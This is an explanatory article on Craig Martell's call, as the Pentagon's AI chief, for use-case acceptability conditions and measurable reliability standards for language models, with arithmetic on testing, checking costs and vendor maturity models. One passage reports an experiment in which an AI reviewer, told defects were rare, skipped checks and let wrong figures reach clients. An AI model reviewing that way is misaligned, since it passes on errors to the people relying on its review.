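# Craig Martell's demand for reliability standards in military language models

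## What Martell asked for and why

Craig Martell was the first chief digital and artificial intelligence officer (CDAO) of the US Department of Defense, in charge of spreading data tools and AI through the American military. The office he led is also abbreviated CDAO. According to DEF CON's *Shall we play a game*, the programme note for a talk he gave to hackers in 2023, he had been head of machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft and head of machine intelligence at Dropbox, and had led AI teams at LinkedIn. He was also a tenured professor of natural language processing at the Naval Postgraduate School. He took the Pentagon post in 2022. The transcript of his last hearing before a House subcommittee, the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025), gives his departure date as 15 April 2024.

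Most of his tenure fell after the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made large language models famous. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. It answers questions and writes by adding one word at a time, based on the words so far. No step in this process checks the finished sentence against the facts, so the model sometimes produces a hallucination, a false statement that reads as fluently as a true one. WeLiveSecurity's *DEF CON 31 US DoD urges hackers to go and hack AI* (2023) recounts an example Martell gave. He asked ChatGPT who Craig Martell was, and it answered that Craig Martell was the character Stephen Baldwin played in *The Usual Suspects*.

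A user can catch that error with a minute of online searching. Martell worried about questions that can't be checked so quickly, and between May 2023 and March 2024 he demanded that companies evaluate their models on particular jobs and disclose more about them. He also wanted the military to write down, for each use case, what must be true before anyone relies on a model for it. A use case is one specific job for a model, with its users, its inputs and the consequences of an error. He called these requirements acceptability conditions.

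### From "scared to death" to acceptability conditions

In May 2023, at the TechNet Cyber conference in Baltimore, someone asked Martell for his thoughts on generative AI. "Yeah, I'm scared to death," he answered, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer ‘scared to death’ of potential for AI* (2023). Much of his fear was that adversaries could use the models' fluent, authoritative text for disinformation. The rest was that the Pentagon's own people would trust the models too much, he said, before the providers had built in safeguards and a way to check whether an answer is right before acting on it. His demand for reliability standards grew out of this second worry.

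Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Chief Is ‘Scared to Death’ of ChatGPT* describes his audience as mostly software vendors, many of them there to sell AI. "Don't just sell us the generation," he told them. "Work on detection." By detection he meant telling machine-written content from human writing, which is a different task from counting a model's errors. He also wanted tools to monitor models after purchase because, he argued, every model has learned from old data and is stale by the time a customer gets it. Neither report of the session has him naming an accuracy figure or calling for separate conditions for each use. Another speaker, Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, who ran the Defense Information Systems Agency and had opened his own keynote with an AI clone of his voice, told reporters he was not scared.

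In an interview on CNN's *Amanpour* on 7 August 2023, Martell said that "the natural proclivity to believe things that speak authoritatively" had scared him. He asked viewers to imagine putting a highly technical question to a machine without knowing whether it was wrong 30 or 40 percent of the time. He offered those percentages as an illustration and cited no measurement for them. He said that he was delighted with the models as a scientist, but that they were not yet deployable products because they hallucinate.

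Martell said it was "incumbent upon us", meaning the Department of Defense, to start by laying out use cases and acceptability conditions. He considered the models already close to good enough for generating new ideas, since a person can quickly check an idea once it is written down. But he said a model explaining how to use a technology newly deployed on the battlefield had better be truthful "99.999 percent of the time". A soldier following its instructions may discover a mistake only by carrying it out.

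Martell made the same distinction with his own car. He trusted its adaptive cruise control but refused to use its lane-keeping feature, which, he said, bounced between the lines and almost always tried to hit a truck. Driving with both had given him "justified confidence" in only the cruise control. An opinion about the car as a whole would not have helped him, and he thought the same of opinions about AI as a whole, so he wanted to "drive industry towards use case-based evaluation of these technologies".

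Three days later, on 10 August, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Task Force Lima, a group led by the CDAO that would study military uses of generative AI. Her memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed it to speed up promising projects, join scattered research efforts into one community, evaluate solutions, educate the workforce, and coordinate with other agencies, allies and industry. The memo contains no accuracy threshold and no mention of acceptability conditions. Martell's statement for the announcement, reproduced in GovCon Wire's *Pentagon’s CDAO Office to Oversee Generative AI Task Force; Craig Martell Quoted*, focused on poorly managed training data and on what adversaries might do.

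A briefing Martell's office gave to companies that November, CDAO's *Task Force Lima 101* (2023), shows the link between the task force and his demand more clearly. One slide explains why the department needs the task force using only three quotations from the Amanpour interview, the last of which is the line about use cases and acceptability conditions. The interview is very unlikely to have prompted the memo, since it aired only three days earlier, but the staff evidently saw Martell's formula as the reason for their work. By the date of the briefing, they had collected 184 proposed use cases from across the department, and their list of work included "acceptability criteria".

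### The argument at DEF CON

Martell explained his reasoning most fully on 11 August 2023 at DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. VentureBeat reported that he ran the session like a lecture and kept asking the audience for opinions.

Martell began by explaining that an LLM predicts the next word from the words before it, and that its output sounds complex and considered because it can take in a very long context. He argued that humans "evolved to treat things that speak fluently as reasoning beings", and so we are "duped by fluency". The programme note for the talk described an older case of misplaced belief, in which a simulation in 1979 led NORAD, the North American air defence command, to think that a full-scale Soviet nuclear attack had begun.

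Fluency matters more because the errors are hard to spot. People often want a chatbot for subjects they do not know, which Martell considered one of its real attractions, but they then have to work hard to tell wrong statements from right ones. He called this effort a "high cognitive load" and asked the audience how easily they could pick out the hallucinations in 30 paragraphs of generated text.

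When Martell repeated this point to Congress on 22 March 2024, Representative Matt Gaetz objected that he saw plenty of novices performing like experts once they had access to these models. Martell answered that he was "totally on board" wherever there was an easy way to check the output, and "very uncomfortable" where there was not. Breaking Defense's *‘Useful’ or ‘dangerous’* (2024) records the exchange. Both men could be right, because a chatbot may greatly improve a novice's work on average and still leave the novice unable to tell which paragraph is false.

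Martell had come to a hacker convention because, if users cannot be relied on to catch the errors, someone else has to find them first. "I need hackers everywhere to tell us how this stuff breaks," he said. Without that knowledge, the department could not clearly define its acceptability conditions, and without clear conditions it could not push industry towards building the right thing. For example, an official who does not know that a model mixes up part numbers or invents steps when a manual is missing has no basis for writing a condition about either fault, which leaves vendors with no such condition to meet.

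Martell's next example was a soldier in the field who asks an LLM how to set up a new piece of technology. For that, he said, "I need five nines" of correctness. The phrase comes from engineers who rate the uptime of networks and servers, and it means 99.999% correct, or one error in 100,000 answers. The 30 percent error rate he had imagined for Amanpour's viewers would produce 30,000 errors in the same number of answers. He could not accept a hallucination that told the soldier to connect widget A to widget B, "and it blows up".

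Martell applied the figure only to this kind of use, both on television and at DEF CON. VentureBeat ran the passage under a subheading about what future LLMs need, which makes it read as a standard for every model and every job. Four days earlier, Martell had said that models were nearly ready for generating ideas, and he set no such requirement for that use. Neither the interview nor the press accounts of the talk include a calculation behind the number, which is best read as shorthand for "almost never wrong". WeLiveSecurity's account of the talk also gives other figures, perhaps no hallucinations at all for a life-or-death decision and perhaps 20% for a translation from English into German, but does not make clear whether Martell gave these figures or the writer added them to illustrate the point.

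The accounts also differ on who or what should check the output. In The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military*, Martell argues for reliable ways to validate output automatically before anyone uses it. In WeLiveSecurity's account, he says a human has to be involved for now and one model should not validate another. Both paraphrase him. The two accounts are compatible if he meant automatic checking as a goal and human checking as the interim rule, but neither quotes him saying so.

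Martell also told the audience that LLMs do not reason, and he blamed hallucination partly on this, since they produce fluent text instead. AI systems have since proved major open problems in mathematics, so the claim is a poor guide to what they can do now. His case for measuring errors does not depend on it, because a system that reasons well can still be wrong about widget A, and a soldier who cannot check the answer needs to know how often that happens. Mathematics is also a favourable subject by Martell's own test, because a program can verify a formal proof line by line, while there is seldom a similar way to check advice on wiring up equipment in the field.

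### What he wanted from companies

Through the autumn Martell continued to argue for separate standards for separate uses. In written testimony to a House oversight subcommittee on 14 September, *How Federal Agencies Are Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he described AI as a collection of individual applications, each with its own algorithms, success criteria, metrics and training data. Discussing whether computer vision could tell friend from foe in SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, he said the department first had to settle "the precision we are willing to accept" for a given use, then build to that criterion and test. He said in the same interview that commercial LLMs were "definitely not constrained to tell the truth". He stressed that he was not setting policy, but suggested that low-risk uses might include first drafts of text or code, which people edit or compile anyway, and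 looking up facts that someone can then confirm.

Martell wanted more information about models than test scores provide. *Pentagon urges AI companies to share more about their technology* (2023) reports that he told Bloomberg in September 2023 that companies should share insight into how they build their software, without giving up their intellectual property, so that the department could feel "comfortable and safe" adopting it. He characterised vendors as handing over a product while saying, "We're not telling you what it's good or bad at," and not disclosing how they had built it or whether it was biased. For the Pentagon, such a model amounted to "found alien technology". He had turned to hackers a month earlier because the department had to look for weaknesses that vendors did not disclose.

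The evidence that Martell asked for error figures is weaker than the evidence that he asked for evaluation and disclosure. VentureBeat reported, in summary rather than quotation, that he said at DEF CON that acceptability conditions would come with metrics for a model's accuracy and how often it hallucinates. It is still a fair inference that he wanted such figures. Applying a limit of one error in 100,000 requires an error rate, the share of a model's answers that are wrong on a stated set of tasks, and Martell had told CNN that "empirical evaluation metrics" should determine whether a technology suits a use.

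On 20 February 2024 Martell took his appeal to the Washington Hilton, where his office was holding a four-day symposium for companies, academics and officials. "Everybody wants to be data-driven," he told them, so badly "that they are willing to believe in magic" (Dou, Tiku and De Vynck, 2024, *Pentagon explores military uses of large language models*). He doubted that the department should build its own models and expected its systems to be collections of industry products. "We can't do this without you," he said. He admitted that the Pentagon had been "too quiet" about its problems and the solutions it wanted (The Washington Times, 2024). He promised to give companies access to government data within the next year and to seat developers beside the military users of their tools.

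Two of his staff gave harsher judgements that same week. Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led Task Force Lima day to day, called hallucination "the number one challenge to industry" and said it was unclear whether anyone could fix it. Martell's chief technology officer, Streilein (2024), wrote in the slides for *Maturity Model Opening Remarks* that users cannot trust LLMs to produce reliable results for important use cases. Martell was more guarded, telling Congress in March that some people hoped hallucination would disappear, some research suggested it never would, and the question was open.

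His written statement for that hearing, *Statement for the Record* (2024), defines "justified confidence", which he had illustrated with his car, as a user's trust in a technology, based on "measurable and explainable criteria" that show a model works within the limits the mission requires. The definition covers all military AI and sets no figure for LLMs. For LLMs, the statement refers to a maturity model, a scale for matching what an LLM can do to what a use case needs, which his office was still drafting when he left. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024), he told the subcommittee that the "biggest charge" for his successor, Radha Plumb, would be working out how to "measure the value of models over time", and that he wished his office had got further with it.

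## Deciding how reliable a model must be for a given use

Martell assessed a few possible uses of LLMs in an interview for Defense One's *The Pentagon just launched a generative AI task force*, when Task Force Lima was launched in August 2023. He was fine with an LLM writing a first draft, since he would correct it before passing it up the line "because my career is on the line". Quickly condensing a lot of text into a legal document might also be fine, and if there were procedures for checking the text easily, "then we're probably going to be on board with that". He thought the risk of hallucination was too high for "anything kinetic", meaning anything involving lethal weapons.

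This sorting depends on whether somebody is likely to find a mistake and how much harm the mistake does if nobody finds it, and has little to do with how hard the writing is for the model. Martell's examples are easy to place because an author reads a draft closely anyway, while a weapon may leave no time to reconsider. Captain Lugo of the task force described a harder case in Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024). A model summarises an officer's email so that the officer need not read it all, and leaves out the one message about a compulsory meeting with the boss. Every sentence in the summary may be true, so the officer can discover the omission only by reading all the email.

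In an Associated Press interview carried by SecurityWeek, Martell's rule was to decide how much precision a use needs, then build and test. That rule suits a problem like telling friend from foe. In machine learning, precision usually means the share of a system's positive calls that are right, such as the share of aircraft it labels hostile that really are hostile, and a tester can count those. An LLM's summary has no single right answer to check it against, so people must specify which faults matter in that job before they can set a figure.

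### From a job to a list of requirements

In February 2024, Martell's office proposed a three-step method for deciding how reliable a model must be, which Streilein presented to companies. For each use case, the department would list the capabilities the job requires of a model, rate how much success depends on each one, and then assess an LLM against those needs. The slides group what an LLM might do into rearranging information, retrieving it (which includes summarising), reasoning with knowledge, and producing ideas such as alternative courses of action.

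Lugo's email summary shows how the steps might work. The model must pick out messages that require action, report times and places correctly, and write readable prose. The job depends almost entirely on the first two, since an officer can tolerate clumsy sentences but not a summary that omits an appointment. The assessors would learn very little from a high score for fluency, so they would test the model on realistic inboxes and count missed messages and wrong times.

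The method starts from a specific job, but many of the department's proposals were not specific. According to Nextgov, Lugo estimated that people were asking only for a chatbot in about 60% of the task force's use cases. The same chatbot might suggest a title for a briefing and explain a safety regulation. Those are separate use cases in Martell's sense, and a single reliability requirement for the chatbot would be too strict for the title or too lax for the regulation.

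The three steps also do not set a numerical threshold. An official can use them to establish that completeness matters more than style in an email summary, but must still decide whether one missed message in a hundred is tolerable, or one in ten thousand. Whoever is responsible for the mission should make that judgement, based on the consequences.

### A scale borrowed from self-driving cars

The maturity model was supposed to make it easier for the department and its suppliers to share such judgements. In a call for ideas that closed in December 2023, CDAO asked companies for a scale relating classes of use, such as summarisation, analysis and conversation, to accuracy, completeness and traceability (whether a user can follow a statement back to its source). It also asked for acceptability criteria "at different levels of capability for different use cases", according to the text of the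 call in OrangeSlices AI's *DOD CDAO Open Call for Large Language Model Maturity Model Ideas*.

The approach followed the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, which runs from level 0, where the human does all the driving, to level 5, where the car needs no human. In DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*, Lugo compared acceptability criteria to road conditions and maturity to the vehicle's ability to cope with them. A model fit for summarising personnel policy may be unfit for summarising intelligence, just as a car that manages a dry motorway may be useless on an icy track.

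Streilein described his plan for the first version the day before Martell's last appearance in Congress, Breaking Defense reported. That version would contain five levels describing "how much the LLM autonomously takes care of accuracy and completeness", datasets for comparing models, and a process for bringing a model of a given level into a workflow. Streilein had told companies that the department should set the level of automation for each use in advance, and that more automation requires more confidence in the model. Confidence would also have to be much higher for releasing munitions than for planning.

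Martell told the subcommittee on 22 March 2024 that he liked the driving scale because people had claimed level five when objectively they were at level three, with a few doing some level four work. Breaking Defense printed this as "we're really at level three" and applied it to generative AI. The House Armed Services Committee's official transcript has "were really at Level 3", directly after a sentence about autonomous driving, so he was probably talking about carmakers. In the same answer, he did complain about a gap between the science and the marketing of AI models, which he hoped the maturity model would narrow. On either reading, the remark describes early 2024 and can't be used to judge the models of 2026.

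One weakness of the analogy for Martell's purpose is that the driving levels define how car and driver divide the work, but not how often the car makes a mistake. Two cars at the same level can have very different accident records. A commander could use a similar scale for LLMs to see who has to check the facts, but would still need an error rate for the specific job to know whether the arrangement was safe. Streilein's plan for datasets could have provided that error rate.

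His advice also fits only part of the scale. He wanted the levels to teach people that "the LLM is not an oracle, its answers always have to be verified". A model at the top of a scale of autonomy would by definition not need its answers verified. Always verifying was a sensible rule for the models of 2024, but if it holds at every level, no model can qualify for the upper ones.

### When checking costs more than the model saves

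Verifying everything takes time, and the same set of slides included a simple model of how much. Blair Johnson of the Georgia Tech Research Institute assumed that a person asks an LLM for an answer, checks it, and tries again if it is unacceptable, until an acceptable one arrives. Each attempt costs the machine's time plus the checking time. If the person accepts a share *p* of the answers, and each attempt is independent of the last, an acceptable answer takes 1/*p* attempts on average. Dividing the time a person would need alone by the total time with the model gives the gain in speed:

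gain = *p* × human time ÷ (machine time + checking time)

A gain of 2 means the job takes half as long with the model, and a gain below 1 means the person would have finished sooner alone. Streilein gives times for three tasks, and the last two columns follow from the formula.

| Task | Person alone | Model | Checking | Gain | Share accepted to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a shell script (a short program of system commands) | 5 min | 3 s | 30 s | 9.1*p* | 11% |
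| Summarise ten pages | 45 min | 20 s | 30 min | 1.5*p* | 67% |
| Extract names and other entities from a case note | 34 s | 3 s | 34 s | 0.9*p* | never |

A model that wrote acceptable shell scripts only one time in five would still nearly double the user's speed. For the ten-page summary, the model saves time only if the user accepts at least two answers in three. Using the model to extract entities loses time even if every answer is perfect, because checking the list takes as long as making it by hand and running the model adds three seconds.

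A faster model would hardly change these results. If the summary took no machine time, the gain would rise from 1.48*p* to 1.5*p*. Cutting the checking from 30 minutes to ten would raise the gain to about 4.4*p* and lower the break-even share to 23%. This is a good argument for tools that show their sources. In CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the CDAO's command-and-control experiments, described a trial in which military logisticians had to recommend a way of moving supplies. Some had a generative AI tool that showed its sources, and the others worked without it. He said retrieval with visible sources and first drafts both looked promising, but he gave no scores. Sources would help Lugo's officer less, because links to the messages in a summary don't reveal a message that was left out.

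Johnson's slides list several limits of the exercise. He had collected very little data, and it came from fairly skilled people. Attempts are not truly independent, because people get tired and bored. Time is only one of several factors to weigh, and the acceptance rate is hard to measure because it varies with the person, the prompt and the answer. He also expected less skilled users to gain more, because they would need much longer to do the task unaided and so would save more time by checking an answer instead.

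### Novices and experts

At the March hearing, Representative Matt Gaetz objected to Martell's remark that there was great demand for AI that would let novices replace experts, and "that is where I think it is dangerous". Gaetz pointed to novices performing like experts, while Martell insisted on output that is easy to check. Martell expected LLMs to work best for people who already knew their jobs well.

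According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Gaetz used Claude, Anthropic's model, to audit ChatGPT's hallucinations "and vice versa", and thought this could sometimes serve as a check. He then conceded that Martell was "dead-right" about outputs, though he still found it interesting to think of the technology as an assistant.

Johnson's reasoning supports Gaetz on speed. A beginner who would need an afternoon to write a shell script may get one from a model in a minute, and can run it to see whether it works. But the formula assumes that an answer is good if the user accepts it. Suppose somebody who knows nothing about the subject accepts every ten-page summary without reading the original. The checking time falls to zero, *p* rises to 1, and the gain comes out at 135. The formula would rank this person as by far the most productive user. Martell worries that novices may check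 no better than this without knowing it.

### The errors a checker misses

If a share *e* of a model's answers are wrong and a reviewer catches a share *c* of those, then *e* × (1 − *c*) of all the answers are wrong and get through. With a 5% error rate and a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors, that is 0.5%, or one answer in 200. Many offices would accept that for a routine report. For the same model to meet the five nines (99.999% accuracy) that Martell wanted for battlefield instructions, the reviewer would have to catch 99.98% of the errors, missing only one in 5,000.

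Even a 90% catch rate is generous for a person reading difficult material. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) collects trials of scientific peer review, where experts read a paper looking for faults. One trial gave 203 reviewers a paper containing ten major errors. They caught roughly a third of them on average, and 68% of the group overlooked that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its data. In another, 522 reviewers found 2.6 of nine major errors on average, and short training packages helped only modestly. If a reviewer caught a third of the errors from the model above, 3.3% of its answers would be wrong and go unnoticed. These figures do not transfer directly to military work, since checking an equipment list, for example, may be much easier than reviewing a paper. But they show that we cannot assume an expert reader will reliably catch errors.

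Holding people responsible for a model's text gives them a reason to check it carefully. The task force's interim guidance held that "a human is always accountable", as Lugo put it at CSIS, and that a user who passes on a model's text is its author. Martell's remark about his own career relies on the same incentive. But a conscientious officer may still lack the knowledge to recognise a false sentence.

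How carefully reviewers check a model's work also depends on how reliable they believe it is. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by having an AI model review draft briefs, 30% of which were defective. When told the true rate, the reviewer looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. The experiment was small, and the prompt spelled out the costs of checking, so it is weak evidence about people. But people could plausibly respond the same way, which is a problem for Martell's demand. A published error rate helps a buyer choose a model, but if it was measured on easier tasks than the buyer's own, it may also lead users to stop checking.

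Gaetz's remedy, a second model, is worth having, particularly alongside a person, but models that have learned from similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If checkers failed independently, two that each catch 90% of the errors would leave errors in 0.05% of the original answers, and four would be enough for five nines. Multiplying the catch rates this way makes the result look safer than it is. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that a panel of nine model judges from seven families was worth about two independent votes. The review also describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an AI agent and a human agreed on 86%. A third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides, so each had caught something the other missed.

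### A pass mark for the whole workflow

Streilein said in GovCon Wire's *CDAO's William Streilein Talks Upcoming LLM Maturity Model* that the maturity model would show users what a language model could do and what they had to add to their workflow to accept it, such as a person to verify the output. He said it was not meant as "a bar" that would rule out every model below a set level. Martell's rule about precision, by contrast, sounds like a minimum score that a model must reach before anyone may use it.

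The two positions are compatible if the requirement applies to the finished work. Suppose an office can tolerate errors in 1% of the reports it sends out. With no checking, the model can be wrong in at most 1% of them. With a reviewer who catches half the errors, it can be wrong in 2%, and with one who catches 90%, it can be wrong in 10%. The office can keep a firm limit and still use a mediocre model, provided it knows how good its reviewers are and they have enough time to check the reports.

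It may need to measure that time separately. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. A buyer who looked only at accuracy might have chosen the first and paid for about a third more review.

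This flexibility disappears when nobody can check the model's answers. Martell's soldier with an unfamiliar piece of equipment has no expert at hand and no time to consult one, so the model has to meet the whole reliability requirement by itself. For that soldier, the scale would have to serve as a minimum standard, however Streilein intended it to be used for office work.

A model that meets the requirement once may also stop meeting it later. Martell told the House Armed Services Committee that a model built before a war will start to degrade as the fighting changes the world, and he wanted contracts to include the monitoring he had asked vendors for in 2023. He said the department did not yet work that way and that its models "are shipped and we continue to believe".

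## Testing a model against the requirement, and what vendors proposed

Suppose an office decides that a model may be wrong in at most 1% of its answers. It gives the model 100 questions from the job, and experts find no mistakes in the answers. This is weak evidence that the model meets the requirement, because a model that is wrong 2% of the time would still have a 13% chance of a perfect score.

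### How many trials a requirement needs

A model with error rate *e* has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of answering *n* independent questions without a mistake. Testers conventionally rule out an error rate if it would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *e*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*e*, so after *n* trials without an error, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. A single mistake raises that bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs more trials to reach the same bound.

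| Required accuracy | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 47 |
| 99% | 300 | 470 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 99.999% (five nines) | 300,000 | 470,000 |

Blair Johnson allowed 30 minutes for checking a ten-page summary. At that rate, marking 300,000 summaries would take one person 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of work. The markers would also have to be almost perfect. A model that barely met five nines would make about three errors in the whole test, while experts who mismarked one answer in 1,000 would make about 300.

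Testers can hardly ever show that a model meets Martell's standard for the soldier in the field, but they can show that a model fails it with far fewer tests. A model that meets five nines has only a 1% chance of making any mistake in its first 1,000 answers, so a single early error is good reason to reject it.

If a reviewer is available, the office can split the task between the model and the reviewer. A model that is right 99.9% of the time, with a reviewer who catches 99% of its errors, gives five nines overall. Testers could support those two figures with 3,000 error-free answers from the model and 300 planted errors, all caught by the reviewer. This assumes that reviewers spot real errors as readily as planted ones, and few reviewers would catch all 300.

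The arithmetic works only if the questions are independent and come from real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions mostly show how the model handles those ten. Now suppose that one real question in 100 concerns equipment whose manual the model was never given, and that the model always makes up the steps. A random sample of 300 real questions has a 95% chance of including at least one of these, but a tester who writes questions from the available manuals will never include one, however long the test. When a vendor updates the model, the tester has to start the count again, because the earlier answers came from a different system.

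A high score on a general benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, does not meet the second condition. In *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025) explain that benchmarks hold conditions fixed to make results comparable, so they usually leave out the context in which a buyer will use the model. Benchmarks also become less useful over time.

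One of their examples is an agency buying small drones to search disaster sites. An LLM inside each drone turns operators' text messages, many of them dictated, into flight commands, and the agency can't inspect or alter the model. The testers need to know whether the drone turns left after 50 feet when told to, and whether it avoids commands such as flying through debris. They couldn't learn either from a score on MMLU, a popular benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects.

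### Can a program mark the answers?

Large tests would be practical if software could mark the answers. Martell's office tried SelfCheckGPT for this, and Streilein presented the result in February 2024. SelfCheckGPT needs no answer key. It gives a model the same question repeatedly and measures how well the answers agree, on the theory that made-up answers vary more than accurate ones. The office measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, and with natural language inference (NLI), which estimates whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. With either method, a score above 0.5 suggests that hallucination is more likely.

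Subject experts also rated the accuracy of the answers by hand. Their ratings had "minimal relationship" with the BERTScore version and none with the NLI version. Streilein described the results as initial and noted that other work had found the method promising. One likely weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. A model that has learned an outdated part number may give it every time, and SelfCheckGPT will then score the answer as likely to be accurate.

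This meant that the Pentagon in 2024 could not replace expert marking with an automatic score until somebody had compared the two on the job in question. The slides describe that comparison as the gold standard, though a time-consuming one. They do not settle whether one LLM can judge another's answers.

Later work by defence contractors has had mixed results. In *Trustchain*, Baugh, Parson and colleagues (2025) looked for agreement between four small open models instead of within one. Each model wrote 50 true and 50 false answers to each of 42 questions, many about common misconceptions, and the researchers compared the models' internal representations of the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 means the groups are indistinguishable, the models averaged between 0.55 and 0.69. In simulations, every model had to generate an immense number of answers before the test could reliably recognise trustworthy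 ones. The researchers still conclude that the method can assess reliability effectively, which is hard to accept for any practical use.

Checking answers against documents looks more promising. In *HemingwAI*, Adams and Banerjee (2026) describe a program from their employer, ASRC Federal. It splits an answer into claims, searches a reference library for evidence on each, and labels each one supported, contradicted or unverifiable. In a live demonstration, a model expanded the military abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". The program flagged the error and linked to the paragraph of Army doctrine with the correct term, Priority Intelligence Requirements.

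On HaluBench, a public set of about 15,000 question-and-answer pairs, HemingwAI detected hallucinations 11% to 21% more accurately than Llama 3.2, an older open model, did alone. Each run used only 100 pairs, which leaves a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. In the test on Army doctrine, the company's own experts reported strong agreement with the program. Because the program treats the library as correct, an answer that repeats an error in a manual would pass.

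### Confidence as something to measure

HemingwAI also gives each answer a confidence score. In one example, it verified 18 of 22 claims and reported 81.8%. That figure is the share of claims that the library supports, not the probability that the answer is right. A single false claim among the four unverified ones might make the whole answer wrong.

A model's stated confidence deserves belief if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. Testers can measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and comparing that confidence with the share of correct answers in each group. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points in that group. If it gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 60 are right, the gap in that group is zero. The average gap across all 200 answers,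 which researchers call the expected calibration error, is 10 points. Chandrasekaran and colleagues include calibration in their reliability tests, and also check whether a model's answers stay consistent when a user rewords a question.

A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless to Martell's soldier. Calibration helps an office decide which answers a person should check. The office might act on answers with stated confidence above 99% and send the rest to a reviewer. To trust the 99% figure, it would still need to check about 300 answers from that group and find no errors.

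Whether a model answers at all is a cruder sign of its confidence. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, consists of difficult factual questions that a model may decline. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading with no penalty for wrong answers rewards models for attempting every question and encourages labs to train them to do so.

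Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong guesses among the questions that a model does not answer correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. In late October, the firm's figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A hallucination rate counts only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and gives the share it got wrong rather than declined. It is easy to mistake for an overall error rate. Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. The first has a hallucination rate of 59%, so it gets about 24 of the other 40 wrong and declines 16. The second has a rate of 4%, so it gets about two wrong and declines 38. As a result, 28% of the answers the first model gives are wrong, compared with under 3% of the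 second's.

A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the time, 67%, and a net score of 43. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model was wrong on about 24% of all questions. This is an error rate in Martell's sense, but it measures only recall of hard facts, and it may be very different for a model given the right manual. Where knowledge matters, Artificial Analysis recommends choosing a model based on the demands of the use case.

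Some developers now publish hallucination rates, which partly meets Martell's demand, but the figures need careful reading. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's published rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within an afternoon. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance. Whichever number is correct, a buyer cannot apply it to a job without knowing which tasks it was measured on.

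### What companies offered the Pentagon

The Pentagon asked industry for ideas twice in late 2023. A request for information that ran from 6 September to 9 October drew 103 white papers, according to CDAO. A separate call for maturity-model ideas drew over 35 proposals, Breaking Defense reported. Nine companies were on the agenda when Martell's office discussed the maturity model at its February 2024 symposium.

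Parsons, a defence contractor, proposed three levels of maturity. *LLM Maturity Model for AI Risk Management in the DoD* (Gray, 2024) applies them separately to characteristics such as truthfulness and robustness. A "basic" model has the minimum acceptable performance and may be well below the benchmark. A "developing" model is at or near the benchmark and slightly below or near average human performance, and still needs supervision. A "mature" model meets or beats the benchmark, performs near or above the best people, and is the only kind suitable for unsupervised operations.

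Gray's example was a tool for detecting ciphers on a handheld device. The buyer must choose the most mature of three models, and operators then check whether its output is reasonable. The scale works well enough for that choice because it ranks the candidates. But it gives no error rates, and its top level depends on how well people do the job. Suppose the best clerks make mistakes in 2% of equipment lists. A model that matched them and met the benchmark could qualify for unsupervised use, even if the unit could tolerate mistakes in only 0.1% of lists.

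Parsons stood to gain from such a scale. In the company's *Forging The Future Of AI Innovation In Defense* (2024), Gray wrote that the proposal had earned Parsons an invitation to advise a Pentagon-led consortium, and argued for a partnership between the two.

Another company at the symposium, Expression, did put numbers on its levels. *An LLM Maturity Model for Reliable and Transparent Text-to-Query* (Yu and Ray, 2024) covers one narrow use, turning a plain-language question into a database query. Its four levels require accuracy of at least 60%, at least 80%, at least 90% and "above 90%", and a buyer may adjust the figures for the job. Consistency has separate thresholds, so a model could not pass just by giving the same wrong query every time.

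Expression's example for its top level is a request for opposing units' recent movements and reported positions during an exercise. A model with just over 90% accuracy could get nearly one in ten such queries wrong, almost 10,000 times the error rate that five nines allows. The paper's figures are pass marks, and it leaves measuring leading models against them to future work. It also promotes Expression's own query assistant, QueryIQ.

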